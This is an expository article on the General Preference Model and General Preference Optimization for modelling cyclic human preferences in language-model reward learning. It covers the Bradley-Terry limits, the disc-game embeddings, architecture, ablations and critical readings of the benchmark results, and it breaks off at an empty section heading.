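# The General Preference Model and General Preference Optimization

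## Why one reward per response cannot represent a preference cycle

The General Preference Model (GPM) is a method for predicting which of two language-model responses people will prefer. Most such methods give each response a single number, called a reward, and predict that the response with the higher number wins. GPM instead gives each response a short vector and predicts the preference from the two vectors. This lets it represent intransitive (cyclic) preferences, in which people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. A companion method, General Preference Optimization (GPO), uses GPM's output to train a language model.

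Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced both methods in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. They first posted the work in October 2024 as *General Preference Modeling with Preference Representations for Aligning Language Models*, presented a version at a 2025 ICLR workshop, and published the final paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025.

### From comparisons to rewards

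Developers train chat models partly on human comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. In the usual pipeline, a pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a list of features, and a small final layer turns the features into one reward (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*). Developers fit this reward model to the annotators' choices and then train the chat model to produce responses that earn high rewards. The chat model therefore does not learn any pattern in the choices that the reward model cannot represent.

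The quantity to predict is the preference score, the log-odds that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ for a prompt $x$:

$$s(y \succ y' \mid x) = \log \frac{P(y \succ y' \mid x)}{1 - P(y \succ y' \mid x)}$$

A score of 0 means an even split, and a score of 1 means that $y$ is chosen about 73 percent of the time. Swapping the two responses changes only the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry.

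Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the standard formula for such data in 1952. A Bradley-Terry (BT) reward model takes the preference score to be a difference of two rewards:

$$s(y \succ y' \mid x) = r(x,y) - r(x,y'), \qquad P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Training picks the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same formula, up to a scaling constant.

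### The impossibility proof and the triple test

Suppose that, for one prompt, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in more than half of the comparisons. Under the BT formula a response wins more than half the time exactly when its reward is higher. So:

1. A beats B, which requires $r(A) > r(B)$.
2. B beats C, which requires $r(B) > r(C)$, and therefore $r(A) > r(C)$.
3. C beats A, which requires $r(C) > r(A)$, a contradiction.

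The proof does not depend on how the rewards are produced, so a larger network or more data will not help. A ranking of the three responses can get at most two of the three comparisons right.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, point out that a population's preferences can be intransitive even when each person's are transitive. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. A reward model trained on their pooled choices is therefore trained on a cycle in which every response beats the next with probability 2/3.

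There is a more general test, which also covers data without cycles. BT rewards can reproduce a set of preference scores exactly if and only if, for every three responses,

$$s(A \succ B) + s(B \succ C) + s(C \succ A) = 0.$$

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) state this result for Elo ratings in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. If each score is a difference of rewards, the rewards cancel around the cycle: $r(A) - r(B) + r(B) - r(C) + r(C) - r(A) = 0$. For the other direction, we can choose any response $O$ as a reference point and define $r(Y) = s(Y \succ O)$. Applying the test to $Y$, $Z$ and $O$ then gives $s(Y \succ Z) = r(Y) - r(Z)$, which is the BT formula.

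In the cycle above, which uses the numbers from Dong and colleagues' worked example, each preference score is $\log 2$, so the sum is $3 \log 2$, or about 2.08. A BT model does best here by assigning equal rewards and predicting 50 percent for every pair. Dong and colleagues also prove that, under a mild bound on the rewards, the unavoidable part of the training loss is at least a weighted average of the squared sum over triples. Richer features usually help a reward model distinguish more responses, but they can also expose cycles that were hidden when coarser features represented two responses identically.

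Preferences can fail the triple test without containing a cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) studies a family of three-player games that have a clear order but fail the test. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55 percent of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95 percent of the time. Player 1 is the best, yet the log-odds around the triple sum to $\log 19$, about 2.94, instead of zero. When every pair plays equally often, fitted Elo ratings rank players by total wins. If each pair plays once, player 2 wins 1.40 games on average and player 1 only 1.10, so player 2 gets the higher rating and Elo wrongly predicts that it will beat player 1. A more flexible model could fix this error even though the data contain no cycle. So when such a model predicts preferences better than a BT reward model, that alone is weak evidence that people's preferences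 are cyclic.

### Models that read both responses together

An alternative to rewarding each response separately is to give a model both responses at once. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) does this with PairRanker, a pair preference model built to choose among answers from eleven language models. PairRanker joins the prompt and two candidate answers into one sequence, so that the network can compare them word by word, and outputs a score for each. The difference between the scores is its confidence in the first answer. Jiang, Ren and Lin wanted to judge close calls accurately, since answers from strong models may differ by only a few words. The design also permits cycles, because the model's preference between A and C is not constrained by its preferences between A and B and between B and C.

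The same freedom means the network can give inconsistent results when the responses swap places, because A followed by B is a different input from B followed by A. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order during training, which helps consistency but does not guarantee it.

The order of the responses can change a judge's score greatly. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports tests of several pairwise judges with the responses in their original order, in reversed order and in random order. On PPE-IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, the judge RRM-7B scored 29.6 percent in one fixed order and 75.8 percent in the other. With random order it scored 51.0 percent, which is about chance. RRM-7B was the most affected judge, and its scores moved by 22 points on average over six test sets, compared with 5 to 6 points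 for two versions of another judge, RM-R1-7B. Rubric-ARM, the system that the paper introduces, is trained with randomized order, and its scores moved by 1.3 points. Developers can therefore reduce order effects a good deal, though the pairwise design itself does not rule them out. According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality, which is also when a judge tends to be most needed.

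A simple fix is to run the model on each pair of responses in both orders and take half the difference between the two scores. The result changes sign when the responses are swapped, as a preference score should, but each comparison now takes two runs. $K$ responses form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so comparing every pair takes $K(K-1)$ runs.

Some methods avoid comparing every pair, but they assume a consistent ranking, which pair preference models were meant to avoid. Jiang and colleagues offer a single pass that compares the current winner with each new candidate, which needs only $K-1$ comparisons. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner is whichever candidate enters last. For example, if A and B are compared first, A wins and then loses to C. Liusie and Fathullah (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, found that as few as 2 percent of the comparisons can give a ranking about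 as good as the full set. Their method treats each comparison as evidence about the difference between the two texts' scores, which works well when a ranking exists but cannot represent a cycle.

The abstract of the workshop version of *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* lists both problems, inconsistent probabilities and compute that grows quadratically with the number of responses, as reasons for a new design. GPM runs the language model once per response, and its formula guarantees that the preference score changes sign when the two responses are swapped.

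### What counts as best when every response loses to another

A cycle also complicates training the chat model. With rewards, the goal is to produce the response with the highest reward. Rock-paper-scissors has no best option because each option loses to another. For example, a player who always chooses rock loses to one who always chooses paper. But a player who chooses each option with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against every opponent.

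Dudík and colleagues turned this idea into a general definition. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that $a$ beats $b$ minus the probability that $b$ beats $a$. A von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities $w(a)$ such that

$$\sum_a w(a)\,P(a,b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every option } b.$$

In words, a random draw from $w$ has at least an even chance against any fixed opponent. Such a $w$ always exists when there are finitely many options, because $P$ describes a two-player game in which both sides have the same moves and one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each side has an optimal mixed strategy, and by symmetry the most either side can guarantee is to break even.

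The weights can be unequal. Suppose A beats B 90 percent of the time, while B beats C and C beats A 60 percent of the time. The von Neumann winner puts 2/3 on C and 1/6 on each of the others. C gets the largest share because it loses only narrowly and has an edge over A, the one response that wins by a wide margin. Measuring payoffs in log-odds instead of win probabilities raises C's share to about 73 percent. GPO uses log-odds, so its target mixture can differ from the one that Dudík and colleagues define.

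The von Neumann winner has two attractive properties. If one option beats all the others, it is the only von Neumann winner. A von Neumann winner also remains one when someone adds copies of an option, whereas a rule that picks the option with the best average result can pick a different option when someone adds duplicates of a weak opponent. The definition suits language models because a policy (the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses) is already a mixed strategy.

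### Older mathematics of cyclic comparisons

The mathematics behind GPM predates language models by decades. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn studied preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. His papers *An axiomatic characterization of skew-symmetric bilinear functionals, with applications to utility theory* (1981) and *Nontransitive measurable utility* (1982) replaced the utility of a single lottery with a function $\phi(p,q)$ of two. *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* describes the $\phi$ of the 1982 result as skew-symmetric and linear in each argument, with a person preferring $p$ to $q$ when $\phi(p,q)$ is positive. Ordinary expected utility is the special case $\phi(p,q) = u(p) - u(q)$, a difference of two numbers like the BT formula. A language model's policy is a lottery over responses, and the average preference score between two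 policies has the same properties as Fishburn's $\phi$.

In *Modeling Intransitivity in Matchup and Comparison Data* (2016), Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims introduced a way to predict match results with vectors. They gave each player a "blade" vector for attack and a "chest" vector for defense, and predicted the winner by comparing how well each player's blade vector lines up with the other's chest vector.

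In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues addressed the same problem in rating systems. They split any table of log-odds into a transitive part, which Elo ratings capture, and a cyclic part, which Elo ignores. Their multidimensional Elo keeps the rating and adds a short vector per player for the cyclic part. They tried it on eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle: one version of AlphaGo beat a second 70 percent of the time, the second always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the first 60 percent of the time. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings. Adding two numbers per program was enough to get all three right, though this was only a small test of fit.

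A year later Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, described the simplest cyclic game of this kind, the disc game. Each player is a point in the plane, and the payoff of $v$ against $w$ is

$$\phi(v,w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1.$$

For points at distance 1 from the center, the disc game's payoff equals the sine of the angle from $v$ to $w$. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a payoff of about 0.87. Read as a preference score, that payoff gives a win probability of about 70 percent. The disc game can also express ordinary rankings: if every player has the same second coordinate, say 1, the payoff becomes $v_1 - w_1$, which is the Elo formula. Bertrand and colleagues use the fact that any table of log-odds between $n$ players is a sum of at most $n/2$ disc games, and prove that at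 most one of these is transitive. GPM's score is a weighted sum of disc game payoffs, up to sign.

A rating system like multidimensional Elo assigns a vector to each player on a fixed list, and a new player has no vector until it has played some matches. This would not work for language models, because almost every response they write is new. Zhang and colleagues had a language model compute the vector from the prompt and the response, so GPM can score responses that no annotator has compared.

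## Building and training the preference model

### From text to a score

GPM starts from an existing chat model, such as Gemma-2B or Llama-3.1-8B, and adds two small layers to it. To process a response, the language model reads the prompt and the response once. Its last layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the final hidden state, and GPM uses this list at two positions in the text. The steps are:

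1. The embedding head, a linear layer, takes the final hidden state of the last token and outputs $2k$ numbers.
2. GPM divides these numbers by the length of the vector they form. The result is the preference embedding $v$, which always has length 1.
3. The scale gate takes the final hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs $k$ weights $\lambda_1(x), \dots, \lambda_k(x)$, none of them negative.
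4. To compare two responses, GPM splits each embedding into $k$ blocks of two coordinates, computes a disc game payoff in each block, and adds up the payoffs using the gate's weights.

In symbols, if $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the embeddings of responses $y_i$ and $y_j$, the payoff in block $l$ is

$$\phi_l = v_i^{(2l-1)} v_j^{(2l)} - v_i^{(2l)} v_j^{(2l-1)},$$

and the preference score is the weighted sum

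$$s(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = \lambda_1(x)\,\phi_1 + \dots + \lambda_k(x)\,\phi_k.$$

Zhang and colleagues write the same thing with matrices. Leaving out the gate, their Definition 4.3 is $s = \langle R^{\succ} v_i, v_j \rangle$, where $R^{\succ}$ is a block-diagonal matrix made of $k$ copies of

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each copy rotates its block by 90 degrees. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of every term in the sum, so the score is skew-symmetric whatever the network outputs.

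Section 4.2 of the paper adds the gate and writes the formula with the opposite sign from Definition 4.3. The difference is harmless because flipping the sign of one coordinate in every block turns one version into the other, so models trained with the two versions would learn embeddings that are mirror images of each other. The code on the model page *General Preference Representation Model (GPM)* uses the sign from Definition 4.3.

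In that code, the gate applies a softmax, which makes its weights sum to 1, whereas the paper only requires that they not be negative. The gate also needs no extra run of the language model, because these models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at the end of the prompt does not depend on the response that follows.

$R^{\succ}$ can be fixed in advance instead of learned. Zhang and colleagues prove that any matrix that gives skew-symmetric scores and preserves the length of vectors equals $R^{\succ}$ after a change of axes, which the embedding head can learn. They also suggest that different blocks will pick up different aspects of quality, such as helpfulness or style, and that the gate will weight these according to the prompt. This could happen, but the training doesn't force it, because the labels only record which response won.

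### Training

GPM learns from the same comparisons as a BT reward model. Let $p$ be the recorded probability that $y_i$ beats $y_j$, which is 1 if the data contain only a single choice. The loss for the pair is the cross-entropy

$$L = -\,p \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s}{\tau}\right) - (1-p)\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

with a temperature $\tau$ of 0.1. The predicted log-odds are therefore $s/\tau$, and $s$ is a raw score ten times smaller.

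With embeddings of length 1 and gate weights of at most 1, the raw score always lies between $-1$ and $1$. At temperature 1, the model could therefore never predict a probability above 73 percent, even for a pair on which all annotators agree. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the maximum to 99.995 percent. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.1 by tuning on a validation set. They trained their main models for two epochs on about 80,000 comparisons, in batches of 32, and cut off inputs at 2,048 tokens.

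### A cycle in one block

The three-way cycle of the disc game fits in one block. With a gate weight of 1 and the responses at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the embeddings are

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.866).$$

The raw scores are

$$\begin{aligned}
s(A \succ B) &= 1 \times 0.866 - 0 \times (-0.5) = 0.866,\\
s(B \succ C) &= (-0.5)(-0.866) - 0.866 \times (-0.5) = 0.866,\\
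s(C \succ A) &= (-0.5) \times 0 - (-0.866) \times 1 = 0.866.
\end{aligned}$$

These scores give the disc game's win probability of 0.70 at temperature 1, but 0.9998 at temperature 0.1.

The second figure shows a side effect of unit length. In a single block, a three-way cycle with equally strong preferences requires vectors spaced 120 degrees apart, so at temperature 0.1 each preference in the cycle is always nearly certain. The three annotators who ranked A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B produced a milder cycle, in which each response beats the next two times in three. Matching it takes a raw score of 0.069, which needs a second block. With both gate weights at 1, each vector can have a length of 0.28 in the first block and put the rest into the second, where all three responses have the same coordinates. The second block then adds nothing to the scores, and the first gives the right probabilities.

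### How GPM contains the Bradley-Terry model

The disc game gives Elo ratings when all players have the same second coordinate. One GPM block without the unit-length rule reproduces a BT reward model in the same way. If each response has the vector $(r, c)$, where $r$ is its reward and $c$ is a nonzero constant, the score is $c\,(r_i - r_j)$.

This doesn't work with unit-length embeddings, because only two points on the unit circle have a fixed $c$ as their second coordinate. One block can still rank responses by placing them along an arc of less than half a circle, but the scores no longer add up as BT requires. For example, with responses at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, each neighboring pair has a score of 0.64, but the outer pair has a score of 0.98 instead of 1.29.

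A second block solves the problem by absorbing the spare length:

$$v = \left(r,\ c,\ \sqrt{1 - r^2 - c^2},\ 0\right).$$

The last coordinate is zero for every response, so the second block contributes nothing and the score is again proportional to $r_i - r_j$. The match is exact only for rewards that satisfy $r^2 + c^2 \le 1$. The range of scores is widest at $c = 0.71$, which allows raw scores from $-1$ to $1$ if the gate puts nearly all its weight on the first block. At temperature 0.1 this allows log-odds of up to about 10, which is rarely a serious restriction.

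### What enough blocks can represent

Zhang and colleagues prove that GPM can represent any pattern of preferences among a fixed set of responses, if it has enough blocks and the vectors can have any length. Suppose there are $n$ responses, and let $S_{ij}$ be the desired score of response $i$ against response $j$, with $S_{ji} = -S_{ij}$. The proof gives the vectors explicitly. Use $n$ blocks, one for each response, and set all gate weights to 1. In block $l$, response $i$ gets the coordinates

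$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} S_{il},\ \ 1 \text{ if } l = i \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}\right).$$

So each response marks its own block with a 1 and stores half its score against every other response in that response's block. When the formula compares $i$ and $j$, all blocks except theirs drop out:

$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}S_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}S_{ji} = S_{ij}.$$

This uses $2n$ numbers per response. A second theorem in the paper shows that $n$ numbers are enough when $n$ is even, if the vectors are built from the eigenvalues of the table of scores. The square roots of the gate weights correspond to the scaling factors in that construction, which is why the paper calls the gate an "eigenvalue scale gate".

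In both versions of the theorem, the required dimension grows with the number of responses, but the trained models use vectors of 2 to 8 numbers. If vector lengths are free, 8 numbers can represent any preference table of up to nine responses to a prompt. A language model can write far more than nine, so the theorem does not guarantee that a trained GPM can represent people's preferences over all of them. Whether a few blocks are enough depends on how complicated those preferences are, which is an empirical question.

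### Counting the cost

The table shows how many runs of the language model each design needs to compare every pair among $K$ responses to one prompt, for $K = 5$ and $K = 64$:

| Responses | GPM runs | Pair model, one order | Pair model, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 |

The pair model's inputs are also longer, because each contains two responses. If the prompt and responses are all the same length, the pair model processes about 47 times as much text as GPM to compare every pair among 64 responses in one order.

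According to Zhang and colleagues' ICML slides, GPM embeds each response once and then computes the score of every pair from the stored vectors. Sixty-four responses still require 2,016 scores, but with four blocks each score takes only about a dozen multiplications. A model with 2 billion parameters does roughly 2 billion multiplications for every token it reads, so the scores add a negligible amount of computation.

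Often even these are unnecessary. GPO trains on a response's average score against the other samples, and since the formula is linear in each embedding,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = s(y_i \succ \bar{y} \mid x),$$

where $\bar{y}$ stands for an imaginary response whose embedding is the average of the $K$ embeddings. One score per response is enough. The shortcut does not work for average win probabilities, because the logistic function is not linear.

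GPM therefore needs fewer runs than a pair preference model, and at $K = 64$ the difference is large. Zhang and colleagues count queries but do not report running times, so the speedup in practice will depend on factors such as batching and text length. A BT reward model also needs only $K$ runs, so GPM has no efficiency advantage over it. GPM also compresses each response into a few numbers separately, so it cannot compare two responses word by word as a pair preference model can.

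### A response that beats every member of a cycle

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, object that GPM mixes up rankings and cycles. Their example is a response $D$ that beats every member of a cycle. For instance, three responses might beat one another in a cycle because each has a different weakness, while $D$ is better than all of them.

One block cannot represent this. $D$ beats a response only if that response lies less than 180 degrees counterclockwise from $D$, so if $D$ beats all the others, they all lie within the same half circle. Within a half circle, each response beats exactly those further counterclockwise. This is a ranking, so the others cannot form a cycle. The argument holds for vectors of any length.

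Two blocks are enough to represent a cycle whose members all lose to $D$. Huang and colleagues spread the members evenly around the circle in the first block and give them all the coordinates $(1, 0)$ in the second. $D$ gets $(0, 0)$ in the first block and $(0, -1)$ in the second. The members' scores against each other then come only from the first block, and $D$ beats each of them by 1 in the second. The construction also satisfies the unit-length rule if the members' vectors shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. After this scaling, with a cycle of three, equal gate weights and a temperature of 0.1, $D$ beats each member 97 percent of the time and each member beats the next 90 percent of the time.

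The paper's Theorem 4.7 goes further, claiming that for any fixed number of blocks, there is a cycle for which no dominant response can exist. Its proof does not establish this, but the claim can be proved with a cycle whose members have the same coordinates in every block, namely $(\cos\theta_i, \sin\theta_i)$ with the angles $\theta_i$ evenly spaced. The score of any new response against the members is then a sine wave in $\theta_i$. Once the cycle is long enough, this wave is positive for some members and negative for others, so no response can beat them all.

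This is correct for that embedding, but a model can use a different one. With $d$ blocks, the members' scores against each other are $d \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$, and a single block gives the same scores if the vectors are $\sqrt{d}$ times as long. This leaves the other blocks unused, so if $d \ge 2$, one of them can represent $D$ by the construction above. Two blocks can represent a cycle of any length together with a dominant response, as long as only the direction of each link matters.

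A weaker version of the claim does hold when the model must reproduce the scores exactly and the cycle's scores are complicated enough to need every block. If the members' vectors also sum to zero, any new response's scores against them sum to zero too, so it cannot beat them all. For example, five responses can fill two blocks this way if they are placed at multiples of 72 degrees in the first block and 144 degrees in the second. With a third block, a new response could again beat all five. The problem therefore comes from having too few blocks, and it is most serious for a model with only one.

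### Adding a separate reward

Huang and colleagues' remedy is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model, which adds an ordinary reward to GPM's score:

$$s_{\text{HRC}}(y_i \succ y_j) = \big(r(y_i) - r(y_j)\big) + v_i^{\top} W v_j,$$

where $W$ is skew-symmetric. A third head on the same language model outputs the reward, so HRC still needs one run per response. During training, two fixed coefficients set the relative weight of the reward and the vector part. The vector part is bounded, so a response with a high enough reward beats every member of any cycle. HRC also clips rewards to a fixed range for stability, so this works only if the range is wide enough to outweigh the vector part.

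A GPM with an extra block and no unit-length rule can represent everything HRC can, because HRC's reward is equivalent to one more block with coordinates $(r, c)$, as Huang and colleagues point out. HRC might still be easier to train, since it does not have to learn a ranking inside the blocks.

They tested this on artificial data built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates four responses to each prompt on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They chose three responses that form a cycle when each pair is compared on a different quality, plus a fourth that beats all three. The models first learned to prefer the fourth response, which raised accuracy from about 50 to 75 percent. HRC finished this stage sooner than a GPM with two blocks, and both then learned the cycle, with HRC reaching higher final accuracy. A GPM with one block failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the half-circle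 argument. The result favors HRC, but the data were designed to have the structure HRC assumes.

HRC also does not fully separate rankings from cycles. The vector part is purely cyclic only if the embeddings average to zero. Otherwise, some responses score higher on average than others in the vector part alone, which acts as an additional reward outside the model's reward part. In a trained HRC model with one block, Huang and colleagues measured an average embedding of about $(0.13, -0.51)$. Its length is 0.53 out of a maximum of 1, so the vector part probably contains a good deal of ranking information.

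### Choosing the dimension, gate and normalization

Someone building a GPM has to decide how many blocks to use, whether to include the gate, and whether to normalize the embeddings to unit length. Zhang and colleagues trained models with every combination and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model prefers the better of two responses. These are the average scores, in percent:

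| Base model | Gate | Unit length | 2 numbers | 4 numbers | 6 numbers | 8 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | yes | yes | 80.33 | 80.43 | 82.29 | 81.00 |
| Gemma-2B | yes | no | 81.80 | 81.33 | 81.33 | 82.05 |
| Gemma-2B | no | yes | 80.39 | 80.46 | 81.05 | 80.18 |
| Gemma-2B | no | no | 80.98 | 81.06 | 80.81 | 81.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | yes | 91.37 | 91.60 | 91.86 | 91.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | no | 90.74 | 90.18 | 90.29 | 90.77 |
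| Llama-3.1-8B | no | yes | 91.08 | 91.17 | 90.68 | 90.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | no | 91.50 | 91.56 | 90.77 | 90.39 |

The column for 2 numbers gives a rough estimate of the noise. With a single block, the softmax in the released code always outputs a weight of 1, so the gate has no effect. If the experiments used the same gate, the rows with and without it are repeated runs of the same model, yet they differ by up to 0.82 points. Differences of less than a point in the rest of the table are therefore weak evidence of a real difference between models.

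By this standard, the number of blocks has little clear effect. With the gate and unit length, Llama's score rises by only 0.53 points from 2 to 8 numbers. Gemma's rises by 1.96 points from 2 to 6, then falls by 1.29 at 8.

The evidence for the gate is strongest on Llama with unit-length embeddings, where the gate adds 1.2 to 1.3 points when each embedding has 6 or 8 numbers. On Gemma, it adds a similar amount with 6 numbers and 0.8 points with 8. Without unit-length embeddings, the gate lowers Llama's score by 1.4 points with 4 numbers.

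Zhang and colleagues write that normalization consistently improves models with a gate. In their results, it raises the score for Llama at all four sizes but lowers it for Gemma at three of the four. The exception is the 6-number Gemma model, which they report as their best. They suggest that a small model may benefit from the extra freedom of unnormalized vectors.

Huang and colleagues' ablations of HRC give similarly mixed results on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. With one block, replacing the gate with a single learned weight lowers the score by 1.14 points for Gemma and 0.40 for Llama, and removing the unit-length constraint lowers it by 0.79 and 0.97. With two blocks, both changes slightly lower Gemma's score and slightly raise Llama's.

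The number of blocks may matter more when the model's scores are used to train a policy. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) normalize each block's contribution separately during training. Their policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 44.21 percent with one block to 56.51 percent with three, then leveled off and was slightly lower with six. They attribute the best number of blocks to the comparisons used to train the preference model, so a builder with different data would have to search for it again.

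## Testing whether it predicts preferences better

GPM can represent cycles that a BT reward model cannot, but this helps only if the model learns them in training and they matter for real preferences. *General Preference Modeling with Preference Representations for Aligning Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two models on artificial cycles and on RewardBench.

### Artificial cycles

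The cycles come from UltraFeedback, where each response has separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues made four datasets, each using three of the four criteria and containing 216 to 363 instances. In the first, for example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on truthfulness, and C beats A on helpfulness. They trained both models from Gemma-2B for 50 epochs, with these accuracies in percent:

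| Criteria in the cycle | BT | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4 | 100.0 |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6 | 100.0 |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9 | 100.0 |

The abstract's claim that any BT model "behaves like a random guess" on these preferences fits only the third dataset. Of the six ways to rank three responses, three (A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B) get two of the three comparisons right, and the others get one right. So a random ranking scores 50 percent on average, but the best possible score is 66.7 percent.

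If a BT model picks one of the better rankings for a fraction $f$ of the cycles, its accuracy is

$$\frac{2f + (1-f)}{3} = \frac{1+f}{3}.$$

If the test covers every comparison in each cycle equally, the three scores near 62 percent correspond to $f$ between 0.85 and 0.89. On those datasets the BT model came close to the limit for any model with one reward per response. "Random guess" describes the BT model's probabilities better than its accuracy, since a BT model fitted perfectly to a symmetric cycle predicts 50 percent for every pair. GPM's 100 percent accuracy should be compared with the 66.7 percent limit. The gap would be smaller for longer cycles, because a ranking can get all but one of the links right.

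Zhang and colleagues write that they measured "test accuracy on the training dataset but with different comparison pairs", so the models had probably seen the responses before, even if the pairs were new. Training for fifty epochs on a few hundred instances also gives a model with 2 billion parameters plenty of opportunity to memorize them. The experiment confirms that ordinary training can find the cyclic embeddings that the theory allows, but it is much weaker evidence that GPM would recognize a cycle among responses to a new prompt.

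The cycles also depend on changing the criterion from one pair to the next. Comparing all three responses on any single criterion, such as honesty, would give a ranking, possibly with ties. One criterion decides each pair here, even if the other two favor the other response, whereas the majority decided each pair in the earlier example of three annotators. UltraFeedback's ratings also come from an AI model, so the test used no human preferences.

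### Two proposed cycles under fixed criteria

Zhang and colleagues address this concern in an appendix, with two UltraFeedback examples meant to show that cycles can occur "even without changing the criteria". One prompt asks about the history of the Mississippi Arts Center, and the other asks for details of a school cooking competition. In both, they propose that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The ratings they list are:

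| Criterion | Arts A | Arts B | Arts C | Cooking A | Cooking B | Cooking C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Honesty | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 17 | 16 | 18 | 18 |

The ratings don't support either cycle. In the arts example, C has the highest total and beats B on three of the four criteria, but the cycle requires B to beat C. In the cooking example, B beats A on three criteria, but the cycle requires A to beat B.

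The written explanations also change the criterion from one comparison to the next. For the arts prompt, A is supposed to beat B because it is more accurate, B to beat C because it discusses the right institution, and C to beat A because it is more thorough. Zhang and colleagues attribute the last two preferences to "some evaluators" and "others", and give no vote counts. It's plausible that a group of people with different priorities would produce a cycle here, but the examples do not show one, let alone one under a single criterion.

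### RewardBench

RewardBench tests something more ordinary: whether a model prefers the better of two responses. The items fall into four categories:

- Chat covers open-ended conversation.
- Chat-Hard has trick questions and responses that differ in subtle ways.
- Safety tests whether a model prefers refusals when a request is harmful, and answers when it only looks harmful.
- Reasoning covers code and mathematics.

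The overall score is the plain average of the four categories. The roughly 80,000 training comparisons came from the Skywork collection, in a version without the overlap with the benchmark. The table compares BT with the GPM that had the highest average for each base model, which used 6 numbers per response for Gemma-2B and 8 for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
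|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, BT | 67.32 | 63.37 | 85.68 | 83.04 | 74.85 |
| Gemma-2B, GPM | 79.61 | 75.66 | 85.27 | 88.61 | 82.29 |
| Difference | +12.29 | +12.29 | −0.41 | +5.57 | +7.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BT | 88.55 | 85.75 | 91.49 | 96.47 | 90.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPM | 93.58 | 87.50 | 91.08 | 95.44 | 91.90 |
| Difference | +5.03 | +1.75 | −0.41 | −1.03 | +1.34 |

With Gemma, GPM's gains are large everywhere except Safety, where BT beats it at all four embedding sizes. With Llama, BT beats GPM on Reasoning at all four sizes and on Safety at three. Chat accounts for 1.26 points of GPM's 1.34-point margin with Llama. Chat has only 358 items, so the difference there amounts to 18 comparisons.

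These margins favor GPM because they use the best of four embedding sizes, chosen by their scores on the benchmark itself. Averaged over the four sizes, GPM's lead was 6.2 points with Gemma and 1.1 with Llama. Even the worst size beat BT, by 5.5 and 0.8 points. With a third base model, Gemma-2-9B, GPM scored 92.33 and BT scored 91.46, a result similar to Llama's. GPM won with all three base models, but its lead with the two stronger ones was not much larger than the 0.8-point difference between apparently identical models in the ablations.

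GPM's largest reported advantage on RewardBench also differs between versions of the work. It is up to 5.6 percent in an abstract under the original title, up to 9.1 percent in the abstract of the 2025 workshop version, and 7.44 points in the results table above. The abstracts do not explain the changes, but the differences suggest that the margin is sensitive to details of training or evaluation. A retraining by another group supports this.

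### The 2026 retraining

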